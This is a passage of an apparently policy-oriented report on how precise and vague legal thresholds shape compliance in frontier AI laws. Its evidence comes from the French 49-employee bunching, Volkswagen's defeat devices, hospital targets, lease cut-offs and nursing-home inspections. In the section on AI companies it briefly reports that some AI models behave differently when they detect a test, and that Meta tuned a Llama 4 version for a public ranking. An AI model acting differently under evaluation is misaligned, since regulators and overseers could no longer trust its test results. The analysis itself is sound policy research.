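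California's legislators deliberately narrowed the reporting duty by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a State Assembly analysis of the final bill. New York's original act had covered theft of weights, failures of technical controls and unrequested autonomous behaviour, even if no one was hurt, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The logistics attack would very likely have met that test.

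*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* offers some support for the narrower approach. It recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria have sometimes brought regulators too many trivial reports, and then revising the criteria as reports come in. But that plan depends on receiving enough reports to learn from, and only a few companies will be reporting, while events that kill people or cost $1 billion are rare. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. In a year without such events, the summary could be empty even if there were dozens of near misses.

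### Changing the numbers

The EU has the quickest formal procedure. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". The European Parliament or the Council can veto the change. The Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months.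 The consolidated text of 27 July still had the 10²⁵ threshold.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. It must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria closely follow the California report's advice. But only the legislature can change the number. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, according to the first Assembly analysis. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will recommend changes annually from 2028, but the figures are also in the statute.

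Officials making these recommendations will have to decide what the threshold is for, because the two obvious purposes require opposite changes to it. If the law is meant to follow the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as developers use more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU's to 10²⁶. If the law is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall, because developers can reach that level with less compute each year. Both SB 53 and Article 51 lean towards following the frontier. That would make sense if society had learned to defend itself against older capabilities by the time they became cheap. In SB 53's findings, though, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

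The effect of a dollar threshold changes with prices, even if the law stays the same. Apart from distilled models, New York's original act covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $139 million. If the price of computing halved, the run would cost $69 million and the act would not cover the model. The amendment removed this problem by dropping the cost test. Inflation has the opposite effect on the $1 billion harm figure, which neither state adjusts. With inflation at 3% a year, $1 billion will be worth about $744 million in today's money after a decade, so the definition will gradually cover smaller disasters.

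New York's amended act allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could try to correct one weakness without new legislation by requiring reports of stolen weights or of attacks that injure nobody, though a developer might argue that this rewrites the statute's definition of an incident. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

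## Evidence on what organisations do under precise limits

A company just outside a numerical limit can often gain a lot by making a small change to get within it. If many companies do this, unusually many cases will fall just inside the limit and unusually few just outside it. Economists call this pattern "bunching".

To measure bunching, researchers count the cases at each value and fit a smooth curve to the counts some distance from the limit. The curve estimates how many cases there would be near the limit if the limit did not exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that a duty begins at 50 employees. The curve predicts 108 companies with 47 employees, 104 with 48 and 100 with 49, but the actual counts are 110, 115 and 175, a total excess of 88 companies. If there are also about 88 fewer companies than predicted between 50 and 58 employees, the missing companies have probably moved below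 the limit.

Some spikes have other causes, such as people's habit of reporting round numbers, so researchers check for similar spikes at values where no duty begins. Even when a duty does cause the spike, researchers cannot tell from the spike alone what the companies changed. They may have hired fewer people, reported fewer than they employed, or moved staff into a separate firm.

### Fuel-economy ratings

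The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls. A carmaker pays nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 on one rated at 22.4. Fuel-economy labels on new cars create similar steps because they round ratings to whole numbers, so 22.5 appears as 23. Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car notches* that carmakers responded to both kinds of step by making fine adjustments to ratings so that cars just qualified for a lower tax or a higher number on the label.

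A carmaker can often gain a tenth of a mile per gallon with different tyres or gearing. If the rating is accurate, moving from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves about 30 gallons of fuel over 150,000 miles and cuts the tax by $1,000, or roughly $34 a gallon. Improving a different car from 21.6 to 22.4 saves about 248 gallons over the same distance but leaves its tax unchanged. The steps encourage small improvements just below a cut-off and give no reward for larger ones that don't cross a cut-off. A tax that rose smoothly with fuel use would avoid this problem.

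### French companies with 49 employees

French companies take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees. About 12% of firms stayed at 49 employees two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

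The number of firms normally falls with size along a regular curve. In France the curve breaks at 50 employees. There are fewer firms than it predicts from there up to about 58 employees, and it then continues at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues used the size of this drop to estimate that the duties cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. That estimate depends on how quickly a firm's returns are assumed to diminish as it grows, and other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%. They estimated the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, mostly through unemployment, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

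Firms report their own headcount on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted employees using the payroll records that firms must send to the social security system, where mistakes can bring heavy fines, and found that the spike at 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

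Misreporting was safe because the headcount on the tax return does not affect the tax a firm owes. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, explain that the labour code uses another measure, based on hours worked, which employees and outside unions cannot calculate, so in practice they rely on the published headcount. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, but barely changed when the real number reached 50.

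Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it explained much, since the authorities threatened large fines and prison. They also obtained similar cost estimates from payroll data, because those estimates depend mainly on the lower curve above 50 rather than the spike. The payroll data are therefore strong evidence of why firms report 49 but do not settle what the duties cost. If many firms escape the duties by misreporting, the cost is probably lower than 3.4% of GDP, but employees lose the benefits the law was meant to give them. Firms that under-reported kept growing about as fast as the others.

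Regulators depend on developers' own figures for training compute, which gives it the same weakness as the French headcount. Revenue, the other test in California's and New York's laws, is harder to misstate because auditors and tax officials examine it.

### Passing the test without meeting the limit

Volkswagen's diesel cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. The official test followed a fixed driving schedule, which the cars' software could recognise from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them afterwards. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal use. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

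Volkswagen's cars passed the official emissions tests, so studying the results would not have exposed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between test and road emissions by driving with portable instruments. American law banned the "defeat devices" Volkswagen had used, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

Carmakers also exploited European tests, often legally, for example by choosing favourable tyres and temperatures. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars' real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. The EU has since introduced a more realistic laboratory test and road tests for nitrogen oxides and particles.

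English hospital targets led to similar manipulation but also to large improvements. From 2001 the government gave hospitals between zero and three stars, based largely on whether they met numerical targets, and managers of the worst performers could lose their jobs. One target limited the time patients spent in an emergency department to four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by 2004.

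Some hospitals improved their figures by keeping patients waiting in ambulances outside, so that the four-hour waiting limit started later. Others brought in extra staff or cancelled operations during the week when officials measured performance. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 people lost some of their sight over two years.

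*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) later provided better evidence on whether patients benefited. It used the bunching of departures just before four hours to estimate what would have happened without the target. The target shortened affected patients' stays by about 19 minutes and reduced their deaths by about 14%. Hospitals also admitted more patients, which raised costs, but shorter waits seemed a likelier reason for the fall in deaths than the extra admissions. A spike at a limit can therefore accompany a real benefit, because some organisations meet the limit by doing what lawmakers wanted.

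The target covered emergency care, which improved, but the harm in Bristol came from follow-up care, which nobody was measuring. Checking reported waiting times more carefully would not have prevented that harm. Bevan and Hood suggest making the monitoring less predictable, which would at least have stopped hospitals from preparing for a particular week. Regulators could do the same with AI by drawing test questions from a large private collection, though a developer could still neglect dangers the questions don't cover.

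### Leases just below the accounting cut-off

A 1976 American accounting standard, in force for decades, treated a lease much like a purchase financed by debt if it met any of four tests. The company then had to record the asset and the debt on its balance sheet. Two of the tests were numerical. A lease met one if it covered at least 75% of the asset's useful life, and the other if the present value of its payments was at least 90% of the asset's value.

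Suppose an airline leases a new aircraft worth $50 million with a useful life of 20 years. A 15-year lease reaches the 75% cut-off. A lease of 14 years and 11 months does not, and if its payments are worth $44.9 million, they are also just below the 90% cut-off of $45 million. The airline gets the same aircraft and takes on nearly the same obligations under either lease, but with the shorter one it appears to owe about $45 million less.

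Imhoff and Thomas (1988) found that, after the standard took effect, companies moved away from leases that had to appear on the balance sheet. In 2005, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that companies had about $1.25 trillion of future lease payments off their balance sheets. Much of this came from ordinary short rentals, so the total does not measure gaming.

Better auditing would not help, because the airline in the example reports its lease accurately and changes only the contract's form. Standard-setters instead removed most of the benefit of staying below the cut-offs. Since 2019, large companies have generally had to put leases of more than 12 months on the balance sheet. A cut-off is harder to game when getting below it requires giving up something valuable. Some companies may now prefer 12-month leases, but a company that needs an aircraft for 15 years takes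 a real risk by renting it one year at a time.

Product designers can use legal categories in the same way. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck, a category with looser environmental requirements than passenger cars.

### Paper mills that pollute less than the law allows

Precise limits can also lead companies to do more than the law requires. American pulp and paper mills have permits that cap the pollution they put into rivers each month, and in the early 1990s they typically discharged about half the permitted amount. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) found that mills cut their discharges further when regulators in their state became stricter, even if they were already well within their limits. In an earlier study, the same economists estimated that one additional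 fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year.

Random variation explains much of this. A mill cannot control its discharge exactly, because equipment fails and rain or cold disrupts treatment. Suppose its limit is 100 tonnes a month and its discharge follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 tonnes. To have only a 1% chance of exceeding the limit in any month, the mill must aim for an average of about 65 tonnes. If its managers fear fines more and want only a 0.1% chance, it must aim for about 54. With better equipment and a standard deviation of 5 tonnes, it could aim for 88 and keep the chance at 1%.

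Fear of inspection could have the same effect if officials pay more attention to mills near their limits. Other possible explanations are that treatment equipment often comes in large units, that a process for removing one pollutant may also remove another, and that a mill may expect its next permit to be tighter.

Economists who study pollution usually call any discharge below the limit over-compliance, whether or not the extra treatment is worth its cost. A river may benefit when a mill discharges 65 tonnes instead of 100, particularly if officials set the limit according to what mills could afford. Shimshack and Ward's results show that enforcement affects companies that already obey the law, but they do not show that the extra treatment was excessive.

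The same reasoning would apply to a required AI test. Suppose a law required a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests on a test of 400 randomly chosen prompts. A chatbot that refuses exactly 95% of such requests in general would fail almost half the time by chance. To have a 99% chance of passing, it would need to refuse about 97%. The extra refusals could prevent some harm, but if the developer achieved them by making the chatbot more cautious about everything, it would also refuse more harmless requests. A longer test would reduce this over-compliance, since with 10,000 prompts the developer could aim for about 95.5%.

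### Ways a company might avoid the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues examined the EU AI Act as an adversary might, looking for conduct that would save a company money and satisfy the Act's words while defeating its purpose. They sort the possibilities by how much of the Act a company would escape:

- A company could escape the whole Act by arguing that its product is not an AI system or that it does not operate in the EU. For example, it might add a human reviewer who nearly always accepts the software's advice.
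- It could claim an exemption, such as those for scientific research and open-source software, without sharing anything useful with other researchers or developers.
- It could accept that the Act applies but seek a category with lighter duties. It might describe a product for schools as general-purpose, choose tests on which a model looks weak, or keep training compute below the threshold for systemic risk.

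Companies have a plausible financial motive to look for lawful ways to avoid the Act's duties rather than ignore them. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. The Act's largest fines, for prohibited uses of AI, are €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher for a large company.

This analysis covers companies' incentives rather than what they have done. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of such conduct in 2025 and relied mostly on examples from other fields, such as Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research. They also note that courts had not yet interpreted the Act and might reject some of the arguments. Some of the possibilities look weaker than others, because the Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, and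 the European Commission can still designate a model below the compute threshold. By contrast, a company that describes its product's purpose narrowly or broadly to suit the law may be difficult to challenge, because it usually knows most about how it expects customers to use the product.

### Test scores that a company can improve by randomising

Some tests allow a company to pass by combining two models that would each fail. Suppose a regulator requires a medical AI service to be more than 75% accurate for both men and women. One model is 95% accurate for men and 65% for women, and a second has the reverse results, so both fail. If the company sends each patient's case to one of the two at random, the service is 80% accurate for both groups and passes, although neither model has improved.

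*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out which requirements have this weakness. It considers a regulator that sees only a model's test results, charges a fee *C* to enter the market, and offers licences whose value depends on those results. The regulator wants every provider whose model fails the requirement to expect no more than *C* from any licence, and so stay out. Every provider whose model meets the requirement should expect more than *C* from at least one licence.

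Suppose two failing models would each earn at most *C* on average. A company that uses the first with probability *λ* and the second otherwise can expect at most

*λC* + (1 − *λ*)*C* = *C*.

A scheme that keeps out both models therefore keeps out every random mixture of them. If the requirement counts one of those mixtures as compliant, the regulator cannot achieve both aims. Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable set of licences exists if and only if every mixture of failing results also fails and results exactly on the boundary count as failing. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions with these properties a "credal set".

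If a requirement sets a minimum score, a mixture of two models must never score higher than the better of the two. Average accuracy meets this condition because the average of two scores cannot exceed the higher one. Accuracy for the worst-served group does not, since the mixture in the example raises it from 65% to 80%. A checklist of several tests usually fails the condition too, because a mixture can pass two tests even when one of its models fails the first and the other fails the second.

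A cautious regulator could also reject mixtures of failing models, but it would then have to reject a single model that is 80% accurate for both men and women, because the two produce the same test results. Singh and colleagues suggest using a weighted average across groups instead. In the medical example, however, each of the original models averages 80% if the groups have equal weight. Requiring an average above 75% would therefore remove the need to randomise but admit both models, even though each is only 65% accurate for one group, which is the harm that concerned the regulator.

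Whether randomising always counts as gaming is also debatable. In the example, men and women do receive correct answers 80% of the time. The mixture therefore achieves the law's purpose if that purpose is equal average accuracy, but defeats it if the purpose is to keep off the market any model that serves one group badly.

Singh and colleagues support the theorem with simulations, not observations of companies. In one, a provider drew equally from three prohibited patterns of results. A regulator that compared the results with each pattern separately granted a licence, while a regulator that also prohibited mixtures did not. Officials who can inspect the service could solve the problem more easily by testing each model separately or restricting random switching. Such a restriction would need careful wording, since AI companies have ordinary reasons to send different requests to different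 models, such as saving money on easy questions.

### What AI companies have done so far

There appears to be no public record of a developer shrinking a training run to stay below a legal threshold, or tuning a model to pass a test required by an AI safety law. GPT-5 may have used less compute than the threshold in California's SB 53, but OpenAI released it before the bill became law. Developers have had few required tests to game, because the frontier AI laws set no maximum scores.

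AI companies do respond to precise limits in export law. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with that speed cut from 600 to 400. It later modified its newer H100 in a similar way to make the H800, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. In October 2023 the US government dropped data-exchange speed as a criterion and restricted both modified chips. Nvidia had obeyed the original rule, and the slower connections reduced what customers could do, but the H800 was still good enough to train a leading model.

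Developers have also tuned models to commercially important tests. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' preferences between anonymous answers. That version came second, while the publicly released version later ranked 32nd. Researchers who studied the ranking found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions before the launch. A law that imposed duties on highly capable models would give developers a reason to seek low scores instead of high ones, but they could still try many versions or tests and report the most convenient result. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, so a result can mislead a regulator even if the developer is honest.

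Bunching will be hard to detect among frontier models. The French study had data on thousands of firms near the threshold, while only tens of models are near 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers often keep their compute totals secret. Three models just below the threshold could easily be a coincidence. A regulator would learn more from a developer's planning records, which could show whether it had intended a larger training run and why it changed its plans.

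## Studies that compare vague and precise duties directly

The doctors, online hosts and French firms described earlier each worked under one kind of duty, so their conduct may reflect their industry as much as the law's wording. It is better to compare vague and precise duties for the same task. Researchers have tried this, with varying success, for nursing-home inspections, company accounts and decisions about whether to obey a law.

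### Nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States

In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad requirements for nursing homes. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a "homelike environment". American inspectors had over 500 federal rules to apply in 1986, and most were soon checking more than a thousand federal and state rules. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) concluded that inspectors applied the Australian requirements more consistently than the American rules. They had expected the Australian requirements to produce erratic ratings.

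Their Australian test sampled 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An experienced nurse visited each home at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors, and the nurse and the team independently rated each requirement "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The homes' total scores had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Even on "homelike environment", the nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they compared notes.

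For the United States, Braithwaite and Braithwaite relied on earlier studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes.

| American study | Homes | Time between visits | Share of all cited breaches that both teams cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, state and federal teams | 20 | About a month | 8% |
| Tennessee, two state teams | 21 | One day | Roughly 9% |
| New York and Massachusetts, state and independent teams | 13 | None | 58% |

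The Tennessee figure is an estimate. The second team cited only a quarter of the rules the first team had cited, but found twice as many breaches overall.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the Australian ones. Suppose two teams apply 500 rules and each cites 20 breaches, only five of which are the same. The teams share just 14% of the breaches that either cited, but they gave the same rating on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%. By the second measure, which is the Australian one, American inspectors might have looked consistent too. Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly answer this objection, because the Australian raters agreed about as often on failures as on passes. But the gap is smaller in the New York and Massachusetts study, which most resembles theirs because both teams were in the home together. The Australian ratings were probably more consistent, though by less than the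 Wisconsin and Tennessee figures suggest. Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that the samples were small and that their conclusion could be wrong.

### Why inspectors applied the broad wording more consistently

Braithwaite and Braithwaite's research team also watched 103 inspections in the two countries. American inspectors could not keep a thousand rules in mind. They typically noticed a problem, looked for a rule to cite, and marked the remaining rules as met without discussing them. One inspector said they used 10% of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. The choice of rule mattered because the same problem could count as a repeat violation under one rule and have no real consequences under another. Legislators had written detailed rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but inspectors gained discretion because they had so many rules to choose from.

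One American team marked every dietary rule as met because the food problems looked too serious to check in the time allowed. A dietician came two weeks later and found many breaches.

An Australian team could go through all 31 requirements together, list the evidence for and against each, and explain its ratings to the home's managers. Subjective requirements were also easier to apply than critics expected. For example, two teams can usually agree on whether residents like their food, even though they may never agree on what good food is.

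Managers could prepare for detailed inspection procedures, and some admitted to complying only on paper. If inspectors counted the residents at activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. The procedures also took up time. Until 1990 American inspectors had to select residents at random, and four nurses once spent 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for this purpose.

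The two countries differed in much more than wording. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the Australian requirements together, and 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on them. When directors rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time on average. American inspectors worked in a more legalistic system and had to consider how a company's lawyer might attack their findings. An experiment in Wisconsin removes some of these differences. Five two-person teams of American professionals rated nine homes on just 11 criteria, with a reliability coefficient of 0.78. Americans could evidently be fairly consistent with a short list, although these teams were doing research and nobody was going to appeal against their ratings.

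Inspectors can also agree on a rating that is wrong. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found errors in 10% or more of cases, a problem that Australian visits routinely missed. Two Australian teams could therefore agree that a home was safe because neither had looked closely enough.

*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, a study of nursing-home managers, found some evidence that homes complied better when managers expected inspectors to detect breaches. The likelihood and severity of punishment made no measurable difference, though the available penalties covered a narrow range. This suggests that inspections that reliably find problems can improve compliance even without large fines.

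An AI regulator could copy the Australian method by using a short list of requirements and having assessors discuss each one and record their reasons. This would suit harms that users can describe, such as a child's dependence on a companion chatbot. It would suit weapons risks less well, because interviewing users won't reveal whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Nurses also have shared training in recognizing neglect, and AI assessors have no equivalent yet.

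### What happened later in Australia

The Australian system that Braithwaite and Braithwaite admired lasted about a decade. From 1997 a new law made homes seek accreditation from a separate agency, which judged them against 44 "expected outcomes". These were still fairly broad, but assessors paid more attention to management systems and documents. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite and colleagues (2007) compared Australia, England and the United States and warned of "ritualism", in which homes and inspectors follow approved procedures but lose sight of their purpose. They recommended that regulators build on homes' strengths as well as penalise failures.

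By the mid-2010s the great majority of Australian homes passed on all 44 outcomes. Oakden, a state-run home in Adelaide for older people with mental illness, passed its accreditation audit in 2016. Families' complaints led to an official review, which found serious failures of care, and the South Australian government decided in 2017 to close the home. A royal commission reported in 2021 that at least one in three people in Australian aged care had experienced substandard care. The Australian government then added precise rules. Since July 2023 homes have generally had to keep a registered nurse on site around the clock, and since October 2024 they have had to provide an average of 215 minutes of care per resident per day.

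Critics of broad wording can fairly cite Oakden, but the inspection method had changed by then, and the royal commission also blamed low funding and too few staff. The episode suggests that the success of the 31 requirements depended on inspectors talking to residents and arguing about the evidence, a practice that a later government could abandon while leaving the wording almost as broad.

### Accountants judging the same lease

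Experiments can keep everything except the wording constant. In Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis's *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011), finance chiefs decided whether a lease belonged on the balance sheet as debt. A group of 49 applied the old American cut-off of 75% of the asset's life, and a group of 47 applied the international test, which replaced the percentage with "the major part". Of those given the precise wording, 61% kept the lease off the balance sheet, compared with 15% of those given the vague wording.

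The vague wording also produced more agreement. Two people picked at random from the "major part" group had about a 75% chance of making the same choice, compared with 52% in the other group. A precise cut-off could leave room for disagreement because participants first had to decide how long the lease was. The lease included an option to renew, which counted towards its length only if the price was low enough to make renewal reasonably certain. If an asset lasts ten years, a seven-year lease covers 70% of its life, but renewing for one more year takes it past the cut-off.

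The finance chiefs using vague wording seem to have been cautious because they expected regulators to second-guess them and thought harder about the lease's economic substance. Related experiments had similar results. *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (Lim and Cheng, 2016) describes an experiment in which 97 auditors were more likely to restrain a client's aggressive reporting when the wording was vague. Marietta Peytcheva (2018) showed people a picture that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit and rewarded them for choosing "rabbit". Fewer people gave that answer under vague instructions, but only when the picture was ambiguous.

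Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, found that the effect of a vague standard depends on how a company pays its executives. They gave a similar lease to 135 experienced accountants and finance managers in the United States and Bangladesh. They told half that executives could sell their company shares at any time, and the rest that executives had to hold them for at least five years. Participants rated whether they would put the lease on the balance sheet, from one (definitely not) to ten (definitely). Under the vague standard, the average was 6.9 when executives could sell at once and 5.1 when they had to wait. Under the precise standard, the pay arrangement made no significant difference. Hunter and colleagues suggest that participants with a long-term focus worried less about regulators' scrutiny of this year's profit and more about keeping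 long-term debt off the books.

Participants in the experiment who used "the major part" took it to mean at least 63% of the asset's life on average, so for many of them the vague test was also stricter, which made the two wordings hard to compare. Hunter and colleagues adjusted for this and got the same result. But the evidence was weaker when they looked only at people who put the figure between 70% and 80%, partly because only 26 of the 67 people with the vague wording did so.

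Who reviews the decision also matters. Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, told financial managers what kind of auditor would examine their decision. Managers under vague wording were least likely to hide the debt if the auditor cared about the purpose of the accounting rules, but the type of auditor had no effect under precise wording. Agoglia and colleagues found that a strong audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's accounts) restrained finance chiefs only under the precise wording.

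These experiments best support a vague duty for AI where a competent outsider will examine each decision. Accountants know that an auditor will ask them to justify a lease. An AI developer may face no comparable review before it releases a model, and so could be much less afraid of being second-guessed.

### Real accounts and mock juries

Studies of published accounts give less support to vague wording than the experiments do. Denton Collins and colleagues (2012) compared 32 large companies using the American rules with 32 using the international ones. In 2009 the median company put 3% of its leases on the balance sheet under the American rules and 10% under the international ones. But the companies came from different countries and may have signed different kinds of lease.

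*The standard-setters' toolkit* (Henderson and O'Brien, 2017) followed retail and transport companies in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, including periods when some of them changed their accounting rules. Neither removing numerical tests nor requiring accountants to apply a general principle materially increased the share of leases on the balance sheet. This is the most direct challenge to the experiments. One possible reason for the result is that accountants who had used 75% for years kept treating it as the meaning of "the major part".

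Evidence from outside leasing is also mixed. Lim and Cheng cite a study in which American companies that relied more on general principles reported profits that better predicted their future cash flows. They also cite a comparison in which companies in 20 countries showed more signs of manipulated profits after adopting the international rules in 2005. Enforcement varied among those countries, which may explain part of the second result.

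Accountants may also misjudge what would happen to them in court. In *Can Reporting Norms Create a Safe Harbor?*, Kadous and Mercer (2012) asked 749 mock jurors to judge an auditor who had approved a client's accounts. The effect of the accounting standard's wording depended on how aggressive the accounts were and on what others in the industry did. According to Lim and Cheng's summary of an earlier version, most jurors found against an auditor who had allowed aggressive reporting when the standard was precise, but most found in the auditor's favour when it was vague. In *Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?*, Kadous and Mercer again found that jurors were more lenient towards aggressive reporting under a vague standard, but were more likely to second-guess cautious reporting.

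Sennetti, in *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?*, found the opposite. People serving as jurors in a county court judged auditors more harshly under vague wording. If Kadous and Mercer are right, vague wording restrains accountants partly because they overestimate their risk of being found liable, and the restraint could fade as they learn how juries decide. Advisers to AI developers would presumably learn this too after a few cases.

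### Reading the law in one's own favour

Experiments on legal ambiguity suggest a different conclusion from the lease studies. Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman (2009) gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of a story in which they could gain by doing something that might lead to a penalty. The expected penalty was the same in every version. In some versions, the law was clear but the authorities might not enforce it, while in others, what the law prohibited was unclear. The students were less willing to comply when the law's meaning was uncertain.

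A plausible explanation is that a vague law lets people do what they want and still think of themselves as law-abiding. The finding supports Baker and Raskolnikov's advice to keep companies uncertain about inspections rather than about the duty, though for a psychological reason that their model leaves out. But Feldman and Teichman measured what students said they would do in a hypothetical situation, with no lawyers, colleagues or auditors to consult.

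The precise rules also differed between the two sets of experiments: the clear law in Feldman and Teichman's study prohibited the profitable act, while the precise rule in the lease experiments left a way to get the profitable result and still obey the text. Together, the experiments suggest that vague wording works better than a precise rule with an obvious way around it, but worse than one that clearly prohibits the harmful act. Before choosing a precise AI rule, a drafter should therefore ask how easily a developer could get around it.

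People also tend to interpret unclear evidence in their own favour. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) had pairs of students negotiate a settlement in a motorcycle accident lawsuit based on a real case. When the students knew which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. Korobkin applies this "self-serving bias" to the choice between vague and precise laws. Under a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, most drivers will think their own speed reasonable. They will therefore break the law more often than economic models predict, but also over-comply less.

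People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Korobkin argues that this hindsight bias leads courts to demand too much care under an open-ended duty. A precise rule avoids the problem because the court only has to decide whether the company did what the rule required. Judging a company by its industry's normal practice also reduces the problem.

Together, self-serving bias and hindsight bias could cause a company to lose in court even when it takes close to the best level of care. In the earlier worked example, the best level was 9, and a company that was slightly unsure of the duty (a standard deviation of 2) took 11.2. Suppose self-serving bias makes the company expect a requirement centred on 7, while hindsight bias leads courts to apply one centred on 11. The company then takes about 9.5 units of care and expects a court to accept this nearly 90%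 of the time, but the actual chance is about 22%. After losing, it may start to over-comply.

Korobkin adds that precise rules can change what people consider acceptable. After a law limits noise to 100 decibels, a considerate neighbour may turn the music down to 99 and feel no need to go lower. Similarly, staff at an AI developer might come to regard a model just under a legal threshold as safe, even if the threshold was only meant to decide which models officials examine. Korobkin concludes that the behavioural evidence favours neither vague nor precise laws in general, because the size of each effect depends on the setting.

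### Comparisons that are missing for AI

No published study appears to have compared vague and precise wording for the same AI safety duty. Colorado's duty of reasonable care never took effect, so researchers cannot compare how developers behaved before and after it. Comparing developers in California with those in the EU would not help much, because the largest ones operate under both sets of laws.

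There also seems to be no AI equivalent of the nursing-home test, in which separate teams would assess the same model under either a short list of broad requirements or a long list of detailed ones. It is therefore unknown how often two assessors would agree that a developer's precautions were "reasonable", or whether a checklist would make them agree more often. No one has run similar experiments to the lease studies on the people who decide when to release a model, or similar experiments to the jury studies on a case involving an AI accident.

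A regulator could run the assessor test before a law took effect. It could give forty teams the same file on a fictional model and its safety measures, and have half apply the vague version of the duty and half the precise one. The regulator should plant several serious flaws in the file so that it can count how many each team finds as well as how often the teams agree. If it measured only agreement, a duty that led every team to miss the same flaw would look like a success.

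## Combining a general duty with codes, technical standards and company commitments

A regulator that ran this test would not have to choose one version for the whole law. Many safety laws state a broad duty and leave a regulator, a standards body or the company itself to supply the detail. Tax law often starts with precise rules and adds a general clause against getting around them.

| Combination | Who writes the detail | What a company gains by following it | Main weakness |
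|---|---|---|---|
| General duty with a regulator's code | Regulator | Protection from a finding of breach, or an easier defence | Companies do no more than the code asks |
| Broad requirements with technical standards | Standards bodies, with industry taking part | A presumption that it meets the requirements covered | Standards come late, or test paperwork |
| Duty to publish and follow a safety framework | The company | No penalty for breaking its own promises | Weak or vague promises |
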